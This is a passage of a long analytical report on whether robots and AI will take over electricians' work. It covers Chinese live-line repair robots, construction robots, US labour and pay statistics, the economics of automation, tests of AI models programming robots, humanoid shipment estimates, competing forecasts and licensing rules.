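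In Zhenjiang in August 2025, a robot stripped a wire and replaced a damaged insulator on a live 10-kilovolt line in 20 minutes, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025). The robot could find the wires and plan its own movements. In Tianshui in January 2026, by contrast, an operator remotely controlled the robot while it stripped insulation and fitted grounding rings, according to China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026).

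These jobs are closer to an electrician's handwork than anything else robots do on site, since wiring a socket also involves stripping a wire and attaching a fitting to it. But unlike a crowded wall box, a power line hangs in the open air, has fittings that follow a few standard designs, and leaves the robot plenty of room.

Local companies are still announcing their first uses of these robots, as in Tianshui. In April 2026, CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026) reported another first use, at about 3,000 metres above sea level and in low temperatures. In May, State Grid Ningdong Power (2026) announced that robots had fitted bird repellents on two poles. A machine that was in its fourth generation in 2020 therefore took another six years to reach some regions. All of these accounts come from the utilities or state media. They describe successful jobs and give no failure rates,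 so we can't tell how often a crew had to finish the work by hand.

State Grid plans to move much faster. It has drawn up a plan to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for about 6.8 billion yuan, or roughly $1 billion, according to unnamed people quoted by Li, in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*. The plan has three main parts:

- 5,000 four-legged robots to inspect substations, transmission lines and mountainous terrain.
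- 3,000 two-armed robots to handle equipment and respond to faults.
- 500 humanoids for live-line work, at an average of 5 million yuan each, more than eight times as much as a two-armed robot.

Yang's *China plans to invest billions on a robot army* also reports a plan to deploy thousands of robots, most of which would inspect equipment rather than repair it. China has about 100,000 substations, so the plan's four-legged robots would reach 5% of them if each went to a different one.

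Li's figures also show a financial motive besides safety. A human inspector costs about 300,000 yuan a year, while official estimates put the yearly saving from each robot at 500,000 to 800,000 yuan. If the saving came entirely from wages, each robot would replace about two inspectors. Some of it may also come from shorter power cuts and fewer accidents, and Li doesn't say whether anyone would lose a job. But a utility does expect a robot to take over most of an inspector's duties, because the work is mainly walking a route and looking at things.

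American utilities are short of line workers too. Steel For Fuel's *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains* describes a utility executive who could find no more trained line workers in the state. Its author, an investor in energy technology, nevertheless thinks robotic line workers are several big advances away and encourages young people to join the trade. The Chinese robots are evidence against that view for standard jobs on open poles, but not for storm damage, where broken poles and tangled wires make every repair different.

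### Cable work in data centres

Published accounts of robots pulling or connecting cable in working data centres are hard to find, whereas contractors publish plenty about moving that work into factories. This is despite the fact that data centres should suit a wiring robot for the same reasons they suit prefabrication, and because the rooms are new and well lit.

Part of the explanation may be that factory assembly already removes the most repetitive connections, which a robot would do best. Workers on site still have to run long, heavy cables through trays and around corners. McKinsey lists wire pulling and fitting pipes in tight spaces among the tasks that humanoid robots might do in ten or more years. The list is based on the consultants' judgment of what is feasible rather than on tests, and they still expect a person to supervise the robot and deal with difficult problems.

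### Humanoids in factories

Single-task machines can't show whether a general-purpose robot could replace a tradesperson. The closest practical test so far has been humanoid robots working in factories, doing jobs much simpler than electrical work.

In July 2025, a live broadcast showed robots from a Shanghai company moving boxes between assembly stations for three hours at the manufacturer Fulin's factory, where they had started work about a month earlier. They completed two logistics shifts of more than 800 boxes each, with almost no errors, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). That is about nine boxes a minute for the whole team. Fulin then agreed to take nearly 100 of the robots. Three hours is long for a demonstration but less than half of a normal working day, and the robots carried the same kind of box along known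 routes.

Western factories have also begun to try humanoids. Tesla uses its Optimus robots for early factory tasks and assembly-line work, according to Burleigh's *Goldman Sachs says America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers* (2026). Burleigh adds that companies are still working out how to use humanoids on a large scale, and that the robots haven't taken over much American manual work. In Guangzhou, humanoids have taken over inspections at a power facility. Construction is further behind. Researchers in Japan built a humanoid that can install drywall on its own, but McKinsey says nobody has tested it widely.

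### How much of a job the robots take over

The table shows how little is known about crew sizes, even for the machines with the most publicity.

| Robot | People working with it | Known use | Who supplied the output figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FieldPrinter, floor marking | Not published | Over 1,000 buildings | Maker |
| Jaibot, ceiling drilling | One operator | One floor in the Austin trial | Contractor |
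| Canvas 1200CX, drywall | An operator; crew size not published | Number of machines not published | Maker |
| OG-1, drywall | One operator from the existing crew | Number of machines not published | Maker |
| Hadrian X, bricklaying | Not published | A few buildings and demonstrations | Maker and press |
| RPD 35, pile driving | Two | Contract for dozens of the maker's robots | Maker |
| Maximo, solar panels | Two or three per robot, by inference | Four robots on the largest project | Maker |
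| Chinese live-line robots | An operator and ground staff | Single jobs, with large purchases planned | Utilities and state media |

A robot that takes over one step can save no more labour than that step used. If the step takes a share *a* of a job's labour, and the robot multiplies the output of each person-hour by *k*, total labour falls by

*a* × (1 − 1/*k*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that electricians on a new office block spend 5% of their hours marking out and 10% drilling ceilings. If the floor robot makes marking ten times as productive, it saves 4.5% of all hours. If the drilling robot doubles productivity, it saves another 5%. Together they save 9.5%, which could reduce a crew of 20 to about 18. Even if both robots worked instantly and needed no operator, they could save only 15%. The earlier prefabrication example saved more than 15% without any robots.

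Savings could add up if contractors used a robot for every step, but each robot needs its own set-up, operator and schedule changes. Nick Hegeman, Maximo's chief commercial officer, told PV Tech that contractors will need different robots for each process, and that going from no suppliers to ten at once is impossible. He advises them to start with one. The main argument for building humanoids is that a general-purpose robot would avoid this problem, but no such robot has yet done tasks from several building trades on a real site.

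Robots have mostly taken over single steps that are repetitive, heavy or dangerous. Robotic excavators and inspection robots come closest to taking over whole jobs, because those jobs consist largely of one activity. An electrician's job has no single dominant activity.

### Whether any electrician has lost a job to a robot

No electrician is publicly known to have lost a job to one of these machines. The contractors who have used them say they move people to other tasks, which is plausible while skilled workers are scarce. Hegeman also says the panel robots don't replace the labour force.

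That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because makers and contractors have good reasons not to advertise job losses, and a robot can reduce employment without anyone being dismissed. A contractor that needs 18 electricians instead of 20 for its next office block can hire two fewer. The two people it doesn't hire, who might well be apprentices, would not appear in a report about the robot.

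## Jobs and pay in the trades so far

American contractors have kept hiring as robots have begun to appear on their sites. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, reports that firms doing trade work on data centres, factories, offices and other non-residential buildings added 80,600 jobs in the year to November 2026. Firms that work on houses lost 27,800 jobs, more likely because of high mortgage rates than machines. Both figures include plumbers, roofers and other trades as well as electricians.

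### Employment, pay and age

Electricians earned a median of $63,190 a year, or $30.38 an hour, in May 2025, according to the latest detailed figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That was 24% above the median for all occupations. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $42,640 and the highest-paid tenth more than $108,510. Power-line workers earned more, with a median of $95,320.

Electricians' median pay rose by only 1.3% from the year before, less than consumer prices did. The Bureau combines three years of surveys to make these estimates, so they respond slowly to a boom. More recent data show faster growth for some electricians. The accounting firm KPMG found that pay at electrical contractors working on non-residential buildings rose 6.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.6% at contractors working on homes. Osmonbekov describes the gap as the widest since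 at least 2000.

Industry groups often warn that electricians are retiring faster than newcomers can replace them. IBEW Local 3, a New York branch of the electricians' union, has claimed that about 10,000 leave each year and only 7,000 enter the trade. The claim about new entrants is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's household survey, which asks people what work they do and counted 167,000 electricians under 25 in 2025. At 7,000 a year, it would take 24 years to recruit that many. The union system alone took on about 14,000 apprentices in building wiring in 2025.

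The table gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey's figures for four trades, with those for all employed people for comparison.

| Occupation, 2025 | People | Under 25 | 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 1,063,000 | 16% | 18% |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 624,000 | 14% | 18% |
| Power-line workers | 144,000 | 14% | 13% |
| Carpenters | 1,178,000 | 11% | 21% |
| All employed people | 163,493,000 | 12% | 23% |

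Electricians are younger than the workforce as a whole. The survey also counts almost 30% more electricians than the 821,000 in the Bureau's employment projections, probably because people describe their own jobs more loosely than employers do.

The Bureau expects the 821,000 jobs to become 896,900 by 2035, an increase of 9%, against 3.5% for all jobs. It also expects about 72,700 openings for electricians each year. Only about 7,600 of those come from growth, and the other 65,000 or so replace people who leave the occupation, though people often quote the total as if it measured growth or a shortage. If every electrician now aged 55 or over retired within ten years, retirements would average about 19,000 a year, so most of the people expected to leave must be going to other work.

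The projections are a poor guide to what robots will do. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of changes, and says it generally adjusts for new technology conservatively, for instance when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. The 9% projection therefore rests mostly on the assumption that robots won't take much of the work.

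### Why a shortage is hard to measure

Economists usually say that a shortage exists when employers want to hire more people at the current wage than are willing to work for it. Measuring a shortage of electricians would require knowing how many each contractor would hire at that wage, and nobody collects that data.

In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 81% of firms with openings for electricians reported trouble filling them, the highest figure for any craft. The figure was about 75% for plumbers and cement masons, so nearly every trade appears short of workers. But 37% of firms in the same survey had cut their staff by at least 5% over the past year, slightly more than the 34% that had grown by as much. The association wants more public money for training, so it has a reason to stress hiring difficulties.

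In September 2026, 47% of homebuilders reported shortages of workers, averaged across nine trades. That was more than at any time in the housing boom of 2004 to 2006, even though they started about 1.36 million homes last year, compared with over 1.8 million a year during the boom. Data centres may have outbid them for workers, but some builders may also report a shortage when they can't find people at the wage they would like to pay.

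Official vacancy counts are more objective, but the government publishes them by industry, so there is no official count of vacant electrician jobs. The construction industry as a whole had 213,000 openings at the end of October 2025. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, called this "extraordinarily low", according to EC&M's *Construction Job Openings Remain ‘Extraordinarily Low’ in October* (2025). The National Association of Home Builders' *Construction Job Openings Increased in November* (2026) attributes the decline in openings over the previous two years to weaker building activity, particularly in housing.

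Within two months of Basu's remark, the same association estimated that construction would need 349,000 new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The two statements are compatible because vacancies are jobs that employers are trying to fill now, while the estimate forecasts how many workers the industry will have to attract. Headlines that call both a shortage obscure this difference. Fore (2026) reports a less precise claim by Google's data center lead that hundreds of thousands of skilled trade jobs are open. That could be true only if it includes many jobs outside construction or if vacancies have risen sharply since late 2025.

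Hiring figures suggest that most construction vacancies fill quickly. According to Construction Owners, 3.4% of construction jobs were vacant at the end of December 2025, and employers hired the equivalent of 4.2% of their workforce that month. Dividing the first number by the second gives an average vacancy of roughly 25 days. Electricians' jobs probably take longer to fill, and the estimate leaves out people hired through a union hall or a friend without an advertisement.

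Macrina Wilkins of the Associated General Contractors says that postings for certain trades stay open month after month. In *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026), Wilkins also argues that higher pay can't solve the problem because it only moves the same workers between employers. This is largely right within a single project, since an apprenticeship takes years. But it is too pessimistic over a few years, because better pay can persuade some of the 65,000 workers who leave each year to stay, and bring back people who left.

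Pay is the most useful evidence of a worker shortage, but it doesn't always rise when workers are scarce. KPMG found that when immigration enforcement shrank the construction workforce in some counties between 2008 and 2013, new homes became 12% to 17% more expensive within three years, but construction wages didn't rise and builders built less. Current pay data suggest a shortage of electricians for large non-residential projects, but give little support for one in housing, where pay has grown more slowly than in the economy as a whole.

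### Data centres and the grid

Data centres account for much of the difference. Oxford Economics forecasts in *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) that the value of data-centre construction will pass that of traditional offices in 2026 and reach 4.5% of all American construction in 2030. The American Institute of Architects forecasts in *Uneven Growth Persists Across Nonresidential Construction as Economic Uncertainty Lingers* that commercial building will grow 4.8% in 2026, but would shrink 1% without data centres.

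In the 12 states with the most data-centre construction, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% across all industries nationwide. Developers also pay for overtime, travel, meals and housing. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the contractors' association, told Osmonbekov that such costs are minor next to what a data centre earns by opening early. Developers will therefore pay almost any wage, and homebuilders can't match them. Hsu (2026) reports in *Union electricians welcome data center boom* that union electricians have had plenty of work and overtime as a result, which has set them against communities trying to block new sites.

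The power grid is the other large source of new work. The Bureau expects utilities to add 58,800 jobs by 2035, nearly all of them in generating, transmitting and distributing electricity. Burleigh reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of about 500,000 additional workers by 2030, but that covers all the businesses involved in power and the grid. The bank also estimates that 45,000 people entered energy apprenticeships in 2024, when the industry needed 65,000 a year. That year, 59% of utilities reported difficulty hiring line workers, according to EnergyNow (2026).

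A slowdown in data centres could hurt electricians more than their 4.5% share of construction suggests, because these buildings contain so much electrical equipment. If electrical work made up 40% of the cost of a data centre and 10% of other construction, which are invented figures, data centres would provide about 16% of electrical construction work in 2030. Building half as many would then shrink electrical construction by about 8%, almost as much as the Bureau expects electrician jobs to grow in a decade.

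Such a slowdown is quite possible. Peter Hanbury, a partner at the consultancy Bain, says in *A $6 trillion question hangs over the AI construction boom* (Obando, 2026) that four things have to go right to justify the investment. Opposition is also growing. The University of Florida cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents or other obstacles blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

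Electricians would probably lose overtime and travel allowances first, then the higher pay, and finally jobs. Some could move to homebuilding, for less money, if mortgage rates had fallen by then. People who started apprenticeships because of the boom may not qualify until it is over.

### If machines took a fifth of the labour

Machines that save electricians' time affect employment in the same way as the office software in the example at the start. If they take over 20% of the labour in every project, contractors have to do 25% more projects to keep everybody employed, because 125 projects at 80 hours provide as much work as 100 projects at 100 hours. In general, if machines take a share *s* of the labour, the volume of work has to rise by

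*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

The required increase grows faster than the share of labour saved. The table also shows how much a customer's bill would fall if labour made up 40% of it, the machines cost nothing and contractors passed on the whole saving.

| Labour that machines take | Extra projects needed | Fall in the customer's bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 4% |
| 20% | 25% | 8% |
| 35% | 54% | 14% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% |

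In the second row, an 8% lower price has to bring in 25% more work to keep employment steady, so customers would need to buy roughly 2.7% more for each 1% fall in price. Even this is too optimistic, because it leaves out the cost of the machine. If a robot costs $40 for each hour of human work it replaces, an electrician costs $45 an hour, and the robot does a fifth of the labour, the labour bill falls by 2.2% and the customer's bill by less than 1%. Contractors would still need 25% more projects. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than an electrician is therefore the worst kind for employment.

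How much customers respond to lower prices depends on the work. Someone with a dead socket will pay almost any reasonable price to have it repaired, and a lower price won't lead them to order more repairs. People are more likely to buy optional work, such as a car charger or extra sockets, when the price drops. In a new building, wiring is a small part of the total cost. If it were 10%, an 8% saving on wiring would make the building 0.8% cheaper, which matters much less to a developer than interest rates or the price of land.

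Contractors could also do more work without cutting prices if a labour shortage were holding them back. In the Associated General Contractors of America survey, 42% of firms said worker shortages had delayed projects. Machines would let such firms finish their waiting projects sooner, so employment could stay steady until the backlog was gone.

Growing demand would also offset some of the loss. If the Bureau's projection is right about the volume of work but does not account for new machines, a labour saving of about 8.5% would cancel the growth it expects by 2035. The floor-marking and ceiling-drilling robots in the earlier office example saved slightly more than that, but the example used invented figures and covered only one kind of building.

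Contractors could make even large cuts by hiring less. Losing a fifth of the 821,000 electrician jobs over ten years would mean 16,400 fewer jobs each year, and about 65,000 electricians leave each year anyway. Contractors could replace about three in four of those who leave, so the loss would fall on people trying to enter the trade.

### What industrial robots did to local jobs

The best evidence on robots and employment comes from factories, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). The paper compares 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, and estimates each area's exposure to robots from the industries it started with. An area with many car workers counted as highly exposed because carmakers bought the most robots.

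A simple comparison could mislead because an industry might buy robots in response to already shedding workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured exposure using the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe, which a slump in Ohio could not have caused. They also controlled for competition from Chinese imports and checked that the exposed areas were not already following different trends before 1990.

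The share of people in work fell by 0.2 percentage points for each extra robot per thousand workers. That is about three jobs per robot, because a thousand workers belong to a population of about 1,650, and 0.2% of that is 3.3 people. This national figure allows for the benefits that cheaper goods bring to other areas; the effect within the exposed area was nearly twice as large. The country added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, which implies a loss of around 400,000 jobs. Anthropic's comparison over 50 years points in the same direction, but with less rigorous controls.

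Later studies differ on the total. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs in Germany from 1994 to 2014 but that new jobs in business services made up for them. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employer, often in a different role, and the whole loss of manufacturing jobs came from firms creating fewer jobs for young people. This matches the arithmetic above, in which contractors hire fewer apprentices.

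Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found in *Competing with Robots* that French manufacturers that bought robots grew, but their competitors shrank by more. *Robots and Employment*, the Japanese study mentioned earlier, found that cheaper robots raised employment in the industries and areas that adopted them, possibly because Japanese manufacturers could sell the extra output abroad.

That possibility matters for the trades because a carmaker can sell worldwide, while an electrician in Ohio can only wire buildings within driving distance, so local demand limits how much a contractor can expand after becoming more productive. But electricians face less of the foreign competition that hurt factory towns, because no foreign contractor can ship a finished rewiring job to Ohio. The French result may carry over better, with large contractors that can afford robots and prefabrication shops taking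 work from small ones.

The estimate of three jobs lost per factory robot is a poor guide to construction. Factory robots took over complete tasks, whereas robots on building sites do one step, such as drilling ceilings, and usually need an operator. The evidence does show that cheaper production doesn't automatically create enough new work to replace what machines take over.

Data on occupations rather than places give only a rough check. In *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), Broady, Dunson and Barr sorted occupations by Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation probabilities and followed them from 2019 to 2024. Occupations at high or moderate risk had weaker employment than those at low risk, and wages rose in all three groups. Those probabilities put carpenters in the high-risk group, plumbers in the moderate one and electricians in the low one, so the result is of little use for judging the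 building trades as a whole. The pandemic, which fell in the middle of the period, also complicates the comparison.

### Office workers moving into the trades

AI could hurt electricians even without robots if people who lose office jobs become electricians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other group of occupations. That is about ten times the number it expects electricians to gain.

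Electricians' pay could fall if even a small share of office workers joined the trade. If 1% of the roughly 16.4 million Americans who worked in office support in 2025 became electricians, the trade would gain 164,000 people, more than all the electrical apprentices now in training, and grow by about 15%. If contractors wanted 1% more hours for every 1% that pay fell, pay would have to fall by about 13% before they employed all the newcomers. It would have to fall further if customers had little extra work to offer.

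Such a rush is unlikely to happen quickly. The union system received about ten applications for each new place in 2025, so at first extra applicants would lengthen the queue without lowering anybody's pay. An apprentice starts on about half a qualified electrician's wage, which is hard to accept mid-career with a mortgage. A quarter of office support workers are 55 or over. That is more than five times the number of jobs the Bureau expects to disappear, so employers could make much of the cut through retirement. In the contractors' survey, 42% of firms also said new hires failed to show up or quit shortly after starting.

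Work that needs no licence has much less protection. The household survey counted only 53,000 construction helpers in 2025, so even a modest number of former office workers could greatly increase competition for those jobs. Simple low-voltage wiring would also attract them. This supports the prediction in the Reality Is Malleable essay that pressure will reach the bottom of the trade first.

There is little evidence that office workers have begun moving into the trades in large numbers. Broady and colleagues found that the occupations whose tasks best suit AI gained jobs and pay overall between 2019 and 2024, so there was no general move out of office work by then. Long queues for electrical apprenticeships in the United States and England suggest strong interest, but published figures don't show how many applicants came from offices or would have applied anyway. The share of American contractors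 who complained of unqualified candidates fell from 57% to 50% in a year, which could mean that better applicants are arriving. Pay has grown slowly at residential contractors, as it would if newcomers were crowding in, but weak homebuilding is a simpler explanation.

Demand for electricians could also fall if office workers lose income. Suppose office workers' households pay for half of all home improvements, and a tenth of those households lose enough income to halve what they spend on them. Total spending on home improvements would fall by 2.5%. Spending on repairs would fall less, because people can put off a new kitchen more easily than fixing a dead circuit. Companies with fewer office staff would also need fewer new offices.

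The money that companies save on office staff goes into profits or lower prices, and AI companies and their investors are currently spending heavily on data centres, which creates work for electricians. But the new work isn't necessarily near the lost work. An electrician who rewires homes in a city full of insurance offices could lose customers if office workers there lose their jobs, while one near a data-centre site in Virginia is turning down overtime.

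## How fast robot skill, production and the rules could change

Contractors have kept hiring electricians while robots could do very little of the work. Someone starting an apprenticeship now has to guess how long that will last, and well-informed people's estimates differ by decades.

### AI that programs and directs robots

General AI models have become good at parts of integration, especially connecting and programming robots. In an early test, described in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, had a day to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Only four could use the AI model Claude. Both groups first drove a robot with its own controller, then wrote software to steer it from a laptop, and finally tried to make it find and fetch a ball by itself.

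The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed wrong advice from the web and got stuck there until the organisers gave a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own. The experiment had only two teams, so it gives a poor idea of how large the benefit is.

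Ten months later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer Claude model repeat most of the tasks three times, while a researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the commands. Claude took under 10 minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 for the team that hadn't. But it still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball, then failed to correct its push when the ball rolled off course. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched it.

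If AI can connect and program a robot in minutes, contractors will spend less time on the setup that makes using one uneconomic for a single dead socket, though somebody will still have to bring the machine and make the room safe. The experiment is less encouraging about the wiring itself, because Claude failed at the step that required controlled contact.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a wider range of machines in July. Models that directly controlled a simulated arm completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. They did much better when they supervised a controller already trained for the arm, but the pair usually did worse than the controller alone. The best models did help with tasks that the controller couldn't do. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes roughly 83 commands a second,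 and the models could issue fewer than one. Newer models have since improved quickly on real arms, with the best Ember-0 score doubling between September and November.

In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola argues that general models could make robot skill improve faster. Engineers now fit each type of robot with its own model, which is slow. A general model running in a data centre could instead operate any robot with an internet connection, so an update to the model would improve all of those robots at once. Isola concedes that these models are slow, less reliable than dedicated systems and open to hacking, but he suspects that the first two problems can be overcome. His argument applies best to robots whose hardware is already good enough. A ceiling-drilling robot, for example, can't strip a wire whichever model controls it, because it has no fingers.

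AI may also speed up robotics research. Berman and colleagues gave models four hours, a graphics processor and a simulator, and asked them to train walking and balancing controllers from scratch. Newer models generally did better, though none got the simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. AI can greatly speed up research done on a computer this way, but not physical testing. The 3,000 test sockets from the earlier example would still take 500 robot-hours, so the only way to finish sooner is to use more robots.

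### Humanoids built and humanoids promised

Makers shipped just over 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026). American companies such as Tesla and Figure AI shipped a few hundred each at most. All the estimates for the first half of 2026 are higher than that full-year total, but they differ. They include a count by Counterpoint Research (2026) and one by Smart Analytics Global, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. IDC estimates that shipments rose 432% and that China had 95% of the market (Koetsier, 2026). The highest estimate, from a Chinese industry committee, puts China's shipments above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, 2026). Morgan Stanley forecasts that China's shipments will reach 50,000 for the whole of 2026 (Liao, 2026).

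| Who counted | Shipped, first half of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Nearly 60,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | None reported |
| Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000, from China alone | None reported |
| Morgan Stanley | None reported | 50,000, from China alone |

The committee probably counts some machines that the others leave out. The right-hand column contains only forecasts. To reach 60,000, makers would have to ship more than twice as many robots in the second half of the year as in the first. Smart Analytics Global also expects 500,000 a year by 2030, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and Omdia expects more than a million a year by the early 2030s.

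Tesla's often-quoted figure of a million robots a year is a target for one factory line. The company announced in October that it had started making its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, but disclosed no output, orders or sales (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the line would need at least a year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 robots a week. He expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). In December, he gave a similar date for large-scale production (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

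Few of the humanoids already shipped do manual work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% went into entertainment, performance, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months. Counterpoint listed no category for construction. One of the most popular models, the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, is only about 1.3 metres tall and could not reach a ceiling light without climbing.

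Factories could probably supply robot electricians if anyone knew how to build one that worked. Manufacturers will probably ship about twice as many humanoids in 2026 as the 27,000 robots needed in the earlier example to make electrical skills cheap to develop.

Mass production could also improve robots' skill by producing more training data. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. If each practised for 3,000 hours a year, together they would record 30 to 60 million hours a year, at least 60 times as much as Generalist AI used for its GEN-1 model. The *GE-Act 2.0* results suggest that this would help but would not be enough.

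### Why progress could be slow

Robots that work all day wear out. Musk told investors that Tesla has to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use, and that fingers are particularly hard to design because they must be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant rubbing. A robot's skin doesn't heal as a person's does, and electrical work exposes fingers to damage from sharp metal boxes, copper ends and plaster dust. A $25,000 robot that lasted a month at 20 hours a day would cost about $42 for each hour it ran, not counting supervision or installation.

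The last few failures tend to be the hardest to remove. SemiAnalysis, which expects robots to replace labour on a mass scale, describes this problem in its history of the first AI-controlled warehouse arms. Between 2015 and 2022, companies had arms practise grasping for months to reach 99% success. Getting from 99% to 99.99% was almost as hard as reaching 99%, and new kinds of item set the arms back. Early failures took a person about six minutes to clear. At that rate, a robot making 1,000 picks a day would stand still for an average of an hour a day at 99% success and about 36 seconds a day at 99.99%.

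Driverless cars are often cited as a warning about such forecasts. In April 2019, Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, which did not happen. General Motors closed its driverless-taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along the street. Waymo, Google's sister company, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but driverless taxis arrived many years after the confident predictions, and first in places the companies had chosen and mapped.

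The comparison with self-driving cars may be too pessimistic about robots in construction, because a car must never make certain mistakes, even briefly, whereas a robot fitting sockets in an empty flat can stop and wait for help. But it may also be too optimistic, because cars avoid touching things and an electrician's robot has to touch nearly everything it works on.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has published dated predictions since 2018 and graded them every year. He judges that they have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that robot dexterity in practical use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He gives his reason in the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Human hands contain thousands of touch sensors,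 but companies that train robots mostly on video record no touch data, so more video would not supply the missing skill.

Robots have since driven screws and plugged in cables without a sense of touch, which counts against the strongest version of this view. Most wiring doesn't require a robot to match human hands. Even if Brooks's forecast comes true, a robot that could only push wires into spring terminals could still take work from electricians in new flats, though fault-finding in old houses needs something much closer to a human hand.

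In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks also argues that new research ideas need 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and that people confuse this with the much shorter time some products need to spread. If that period began around 2022 for robot foundation models, it would end between 2032 and 2042. The 2026 results suggest that some skills are ahead of that schedule.

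Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects trades such as electrician, plumber and carpenter to need people "for a very long time". In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Goldberg described a debate staged at a large robotics conference. About 80% of the 3,000 people attending voted beforehand that humanoids would not replace most human workers by 2050, and 90% did afterwards. Goldberg thinks they were persuaded by the argument that unemployment has stayed fairly steady through a century of inventions. Roboticists have no special expertise in economics, however, and overall unemployment can stay steady even if there is less work for electricians.

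The forecasts in this table, some of which come from earlier sections, depend on different assumptions.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| David Reger, Neura Robotics | Machines do all physical work within two to five years | Skills transfer to every trade almost as fast as makers can build robots |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2026 | Optimus goes to other companies around the end of 2027 | Tesla fixes the hands, the wear and the AI in about a year |
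| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic, May 2025 | Robots lag behind office AI for only about a decade | The main obstacle is missing data |
| Benjie Holson, December 2025 | Useful home robots are at least six years away | Progress stays faster than Holson first expected, but each step towards generality needs far more data |
| Brooks, January 2026 | Robot hands fall far short of human ones beyond 2036 | Today's hands and training methods can't capture touch |
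| Ken Goldberg, Berkeley | People do the trades for a very long time | Dexterity improves much more slowly than walking and running have |

Musk and Reger run companies that sell robots, and Musk has a poor record of predicting dates. Goldberg's forecast is hard to test because it has no year. Brooks and Douglas disagree about whether robots without touch sensors will keep getting better at work such as tightening terminals if they are trained on much more data. Researchers can measure this, and so far such robots have improved faster than Brooks's essay would suggest, mostly on short tasks with a clear view of the work.

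### Licences in three places

A robot with an electrician's skills would still enter a regulated trade. The United States has no national electrician's licence, so the rules depend on the state and sometimes the city. England does not require electricians to have a licence.

| | Washington State | Texas | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do wiring for pay | Certified electricians, and trainees under supervision | Licensed electricians, and apprentices under supervision | Anyone competent to do it safely |
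| Trainees per fully qualified electrician | Usually one | No statewide limit | No legal limit |
| Who checks the work | State or city inspectors | City inspectors; often nobody outside cities | The local building authority, or a registered electrician certifying their own work |
| Low-voltage wiring, such as data cable | Needs its own certificate | Mostly exempt from the licence | No licence |
| May householders wire their own homes? | Yes, with a permit | Yes, unless the city forbids it | Yes, but they must report larger jobs |

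In England, the electrical jobs that must be reported include adding a circuit, replacing the fuse box and some work near a bath or shower, but not replacing a socket. A registered electrician can certify the reportable jobs without an inspector's visit.

These rules apply to people and don't specifically cover robots. If an autonomous robot wired a room in Washington, it would be unclear whether the electrician had done the work with a tool or somebody uncertified had done it. The more the robot decides for itself, the harder it is to call it a tool. In England the question hardly arises, because the law focuses on competence and the safety of the result. Texas already leaves low-voltage lighting and data cable largely unrestricted, so the simpler wiring that Alter worries about would have little legal protection there.

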